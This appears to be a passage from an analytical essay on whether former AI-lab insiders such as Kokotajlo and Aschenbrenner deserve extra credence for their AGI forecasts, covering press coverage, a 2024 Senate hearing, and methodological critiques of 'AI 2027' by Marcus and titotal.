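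For AI, this would predict that the people who train models are less certain about the future than the executives, policy staff and investors around them. Aschenbrenner worked on controlling future systems and Kokotajlo on governance, so both might belong in the trough. Shumer, who uses AI tools all day and writes that he isn't making predictions, fits there even better. But Coxon worked on pretraining, close to the centre, and showed little hesitation about the danger. Examples like these can't establish the pattern, because it is easy to place a few people on the graph after hearing what they think.

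Research on climate modelling also challenges the certainty trough. Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they work with. She found it difficult to separate the producers of knowledge from its users, because people at several sites build each model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their models' shortcomings. Both problems arise in AI labs. Researchers there use the models they build. METR discounted the guesses of Anthropic's staff about the newest model, and the staff were probably too close to it to judge its effect on the company.

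It is unclear whether anyone has tested the trough on AI researchers. For *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues interviewed 108 machine-learning researchers about how they cope with hype when they write, but the interviews weren't designed to compare people's certainty at different distances from the work.

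A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Someone could ask the people who train models, their colleagues in policy and sales, and outside researchers for a range of dates in which they think some milestone has an 80% chance of occurring. If MacKenzie is right, the policy and sales staff will give the narrowest ranges. Once the milestone was reached, it would be more useful to count how many of each group's ranges contained the true date, because the group with the widest ranges could still be the least accurate.

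### Former insiders who disagree

People who have worked at a lab disagree about AGI, so access to one does not lead everyone to the same conclusion. *local maximum* (2026), a personal blog, describes an industry split between people who expect runaway progress and people who think the current approach is finished, and its author is confident that nobody knows.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a much later date for AGI than Kokotajlo in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Sutskever now expects AI to need new architectures and new ways of learning, according to *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*. He also suspects that labs train models to do well on tests without making them reliable elsewhere. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further. In September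 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

LeCun now benefits financially if people doubt language models, because he left Meta to start a company developing a different kind of AI. But Kapoor and Narayanan already listed him among the sceptics in 2024, when he worked for Meta and it was spending heavily on language models. His opinion came before his financial interest in it, just as Kokotajlo's general view came before his job at OpenAI.

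These disagreements show that experience at a frontier lab isn't enough to establish when AGI will arrive. A reader who believes Kokotajlo because he worked at OpenAI has the same reason to believe Karpathy, who was there at the start. The reader needs another basis for choosing between them, such as their arguments or forecasting records.

These men had different jobs, saw different results and left at different times, so the spread in their views doesn't show that inside knowledge is worthless or that the truth lies in the middle. A few famous people are also a poor sample of the thousands who have worked at the labs, and journalists have good reason to seek out those with striking opinions.

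Some of the disagreement is also smaller than it sounds. A decade is a rough figure, and Lifland once expected AGI in the mid-2030s. LeCun is talking about whether one method can reach human-level intelligence, not when AI will get there. Kokotajlo's nearest milestone is AI that can take over software engineering at an AGI company. Language models could do that and still fall short of what LeCun means by human-level intelligence, so both men could be right.

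## How did the press, officials and other researchers treat the credential?

Most people who recommended these forecasts to a wider audience cited the authors' jobs along with their past predictions, the risks they had taken, or the argument itself. Reviewers who disliked the forecasts mostly ignored the jobs and criticized the method.

### Introducing Kokotajlo

Scott Alexander introduced "AI 2027" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, mainly by praising Kokotajlo's track record. He opens with Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing the errors. He mentions OpenAI only afterwards, as a company that noticed the same talent and hired Kokotajlo a year later. Alexander even treats the job as an obstacle, because Kokotajlo couldn't speculate freely in public while he worked there, and his promised sequel about 2027 never appeared. The hiring shows that OpenAI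 thought well of his forecasting, but it doesn't show that he learned secrets there.

Alexander had helped write the scenario, so he was not a neutral judge. He openly compares his role to that of a Hollywood actor who interviews an aid expert about a famine so that people will listen to the expert. He also warns readers that the team doesn't expect to be as lucky as last time.

Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* gave the job more prominence in his April 2025 column, available in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He describes Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher who left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, and says he wrote detailed internal reports there on how the race for AGI might unfold. Kokotajlo had practised this kind of forecasting inside a lab, but outsiders can't read the reports to judge their quality. Roose also calls several of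 the 2021 predictions prescient.

Roose did not accept the forecast, despite the access and track record behind it. He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence. He also distrusted forecasts of progress without bottlenecks. He still thought the exercise was worth doing.

Neither Alexander nor Roose mentions the equity that Kokotajlo risked when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Only Nanda, in his reply to Gyges, used it as a defence. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk the equity is a good reason to think he is sincere, but sincere people often make bad forecasts.

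The following month, the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his *New York Times* podcast, in an episode titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat introduced him as an AI researcher with a dramatic forecast, and they discussed the scenario at length before Douthat brought up OpenAI. He then asked what the leaders of AI companies expect to happen, a sensible question for a former employee. Kokotajlo hesitated and said it was hard to know what they really thought, but that people at the highest level of these companies had for years discussed losing control of AI and the danger of an AI-backed dictatorship. His example was an argument among OpenAI's founders over who would control the company, which he took from emails that had surfaced in court and that anyone could check.

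Kokotajlo also told Douthat that when GPT-3 came out in 2020, he became convinced AI would transform the world in his lifetime, perhaps within a decade or so. He did not join OpenAI until 2022.

### Vouching for Aschenbrenner

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two years at OpenAI and overlapped with Aschenbrenner there. When "Situational Awareness" came out, Aaronson wrote on his blog that it was one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. He vouched for Aschenbrenner as a friend he had come to respect at work, and said Aschenbrenner had foreseen the Covid lockdowns and the AI boom before most people. But he mostly praised the clarity and concreteness of the essay's case. He recommended reading it without asking people to believe it, and said he didn't know how its predictions would look in 2030.

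One of Aaronson's readers, who signed as Y, stopped reading the essay at the claim that only a few hundred people had "situational awareness". Y thought tens of thousands had surely reached the same conclusions from public data. Y went back to the essay only because Aaronson knew and respected its author. After reading a little over half, Y found its argument "very compelling" but still thought the figure of a few hundred was wrong.

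Y is one person who already agreed with much of the forecast. To measure how much the credential persuades people in general, a researcher could give similar groups the same essay, attributed for example to a former OpenAI employee, an academic or a chief executive, and compare how far each group's estimates moved.

Another reader, Seth Finkelstein, accepted that Aschenbrenner had the technical knowledge to argue his case well but still rejected the conclusion. He compared it to the old promise that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter. People who made that promise could describe the physics correctly and still be wrong about the price. Aaronson replied that nuclear weapons did transform geopolitics, and that regulators and environmentalists had kept nuclear power from becoming cheap. If he is right about the regulators, Finkelstein's point gets stronger, since no one could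 have predicted what regulators would do from knowing how a reactor works.

Investors made more of Aschenbrenner's access. Graham Duncan, who put money into his hedge fund and advises it, told Fortune's Goldman that Aschenbrenner and his research director, Carl Shulman, were insiders building a fund around their own view, not outsiders looking for opportunities. But an event in January 2025 settled Duncan's opinion. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and many investors panicked. Aschenbrenner and Shulman, who had been following DeepSeek, thought the market was overreacting and bought shares. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI nine months earlier, and R1 was a public model made by another company, so he had probably been paying closer attention than other investors rather than relying on inside access.

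The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, which gave it a limited track record, but some observers wondered how much of the success was luck. For example, the fund disclosed about $459 million in options that would pay off if Intel's shares rose. The shares rose that summer after the US government and Nvidia invested in the company, but a correct bet on Intel is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

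Aschenbrenner's representative denied the party story about OpenAI's chips and said that Aschenbrenner discusses AI trends using public information. This seems to conflict with Duncan's praise for an insider's perspective, but both can be true if "insider" means someone with field knowledge and well-informed friends.

People who had shared Aschenbrenner's access were often less impressed by it. Several former OpenAI colleagues saw him as a lucky novice, and one, now a founder, couldn't think of anyone who would trust someone so young with no experience managing a fund. Those doubts were about his investing, and some of the AI safety researchers who disliked what he had done agreed with most of his predictions. Sholto Douglas, a friend of his at Anthropic, gave his heavy bet on his own forecast as another reason to believe him. A spokesperson said nearly all his net worth is in the fund. The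 bet shows conviction, as Kokotajlo's refusal did, but Aschenbrenner stands to get rich if investors come to share his view.

In a "reality check" in its June 2024 summary of the essay, Axios said that Aschenbrenner was an AI investor and so not a disinterested party, and that his view of AGI was a minority one in the industry. The governance expert who told *Fortune* that Aschenbrenner had written up common wisdom inside the frontier labs could also be right, because most of the AI industry works elsewhere.

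### Insiders before the Senate

On September 17, 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Senator Richard Blumenthal's office advertised the witnesses' "firsthand experience in the industry" in its announcement, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The witnesses were William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta; and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Kokotajlo testified.

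In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said the witnesses had seen "firsthand how those companies dealt with safety issues" and praised their courage in coming forward. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, contrasted them with the executives who had testified earlier and who, he said, always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying. The senators thus cited the witnesses' access, independence and courage, which are all good reasons to believe a witness about what happened inside a company.

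Blumenthal overstated Toner's access when he said that all four had been involved in developing AI for Meta, Google or OpenAI. She had served on OpenAI's nonprofit board while working full-time at a Georgetown University research centre, so she could speak about the company's governance and what its people believed. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) concentrates on subjects that are discussed differently inside the leading AI companies than outside them.

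Toner told the senators that outsiders and people inside the AI companies differed most on AGI. Outsiders often treat it as science fiction or marketing, while many insiders think they might build it in 10 or 20 years and some think it could be one to three years away. She said she did not know how long there was to prepare. Blumenthal had already called one to three years "the latest prediction" in his opening remarks. Toner attributed that range only to some people in the companies, so anyone who remembered only Blumenthal's version would have mistaken the most aggressive insiders' forecast for the view of all insiders.

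Saunders's own forecast was that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. As evidence he cited o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He said that on problems from an international computing competition he had spent years training for at school, OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal. He had left the company in February, and the announcement was public. His background helped him judge how hard the problems were, but thousands of other programmers could judge that too.

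Unlike a forecast, his account of OpenAI's security described something he had witnessed. He said that for long periods, weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other employees get around the access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. That claim could be checked against OpenAI's records or with his former colleagues. He was also speaking under oath, which adds a good deal of weight to a claim like this but very little to a forecast.

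The hearing's effect is hard to judge. Blumenthal and Hawley already had a draft framework for regulating AI, with licensing, an independent oversight body and liability for harms, so these proposals can't be traced to what the insiders told them that day. The senators were looking for support for the framework, and Blumenthal invited the witnesses to suggest improvements.

### The vice president's reading

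The best-known official reader of "AI 2027" is JD Vance, the US vice president. In a later interview with Douthat, after describing his worries about AI, he said that he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", but had not listened to the podcast. He was referring to Kokotajlo as Douthat's guest, and did not indicate whether Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI had made him take the scenario more seriously.

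Vance did not say that he agreed with "AI 2027." When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. One reader of the exchange thought the scenario had failed, because Vance seemed to see a pause mainly as something that might help China. Another thought it was a great success for any single piece of writing to have the vice president discuss a pause at all, and pointed out that Washington had been preoccupied with competition with China for over a decade. That history makes it impossible to credit or blame "AI 2027" for his concern about an arms race.

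Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, writes that many of AI 2027's talking points have resonated in Washington and that the country has built its entire national policy around the idea of imminent AGI. He names no policy that changed because of the scenario. He also reports that after Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry because he felt he had been sold a false story. If that is accurate, Krishnan had paid attention to the date, but it doesn't show that he had acted on it. Kokotajlo had told Douthat in May 2025 that 2028 was more likely than 2027, and in April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier again.

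The fact that Vance read "AI 2027" has since become a credential too. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers the team's next essay, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. It mentions that Vance read "AI 2027" and still calls Kokotajlo a former OpenAI researcher, more than two years after he left. Rodriguez and Cox also introduce the new essay by saying that millions of people, including Vance, read the old one. Any private information Kokotajlo took with him is probably out of date by now, and having a famous reader is not evidence for a forecast date.

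### Reviewers who judged the method

Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, read "AI 2027" for Roose's column and said that the forecast did not seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence" or in how AI was actually developing. He runs an AI lab, so readers who judge by credentials will find relevant credentials on both sides. The Star does not report any specific error he found or any direct reply from the team. The supplements do cite measurements, so his remark is too general to be a strong objection to them.

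Marcus was more specific. In his original review, Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, grants that "the authors have chops" and that they are worth listening to, and then objects that they describe one future in detail without giving probabilities for the alternatives. He illustrates the problem with eight conditions that must all come true, each with a chance of 5%:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004, or about 1 in 26 billion

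Marcus calls 5% generous, but the result depends almost entirely on that number. If each of the eight conditions has a 50% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 1 in 256. At 90% each, it is 43%. Marcus also assumes, for simplicity, that the conditions are independent, although several of the later steps become more likely if AI automates coding early. The calculation shows why nobody should expect a long story to come true in every detail. It is much less informative about when the superhuman coder will arrive. Marcus found the supplement on that question thoughtful, and noted that only one of its three forecasts gave even a 50% chance by 2027.

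Marcus's objection about mechanism is harder to dismiss. In the scenario, AI systems improve by training on synthetic data. Marcus accepts that this works for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. He doubts that it works for questions such as what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy, because nobody can verify the data. Kokotajlo told Douthat that the companies were concentrating on coding first, and that automated coding would then speed up the research needed for everything else. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't explain how the later systems would learn what can't be checked. Roose also stopped accepting the scenario at roughly this point.

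Marcus thought it very unlikely that agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led hardly any of the company's AI research in early 2026 but about a quarter of it by August. If the index is sound, Marcus was roughly right about 2025, but the rise by August casts doubt on his view that the scenario was too early by "years if not decades".

The team's acknowledgements list Marcus among the people who reviewed its text, but this did not mean he endorsed it. He says he read a small part of the draft, while a commenter on a later critique said the team had sent him all of it, along with the research behind it.

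That later critique came from titotal, a blogger and computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI. titotal ignored the story and read the code behind the timelines forecast. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that calls the critique phenomenal, picks out its main target, the option of making each doubling of the time horizon 10% quicker than the last. Starting from the supplement's 4.5 months, all the doublings together, however many there are, take a limited time:

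4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite less than four years after the starting date, however short it was at first. When one Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal accepted that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation for a short period, but found no good evidence for choosing it, and objected that the original model included no uncertainty in the 10%.

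titotal also caught a mistake about the internal lead. The supplement argued that labs were releasing models sooner after training than they used to, and took this as a reason to expect faster growth. It is really a reason to expect slower growth. Suppose a lab releases one model seven months after finishing it and the next model one month after finishing it, and the two releases are a year apart. The lab finished the models 12 + 7 − 1 = 18 months apart, so progress inside it was slower than the release dates suggest. This was an argument about what happens inside labs, and an outsider corrected it with arithmetic.

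Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before it was published. He agreed to remove the argument about release dates and promised several other changes, but still disagreed about method. His revised model also allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. titotal thought the revised model answered some of the objections, but not most of them.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the substance of titotal's critique but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match between the model and past data. One respondent objected that titotal never said how likely AGI was by 2030, which matters to anyone deciding how to prepare. That is a reasonable question, but a critic can show that a model doesn't support its dates without having better dates to offer.
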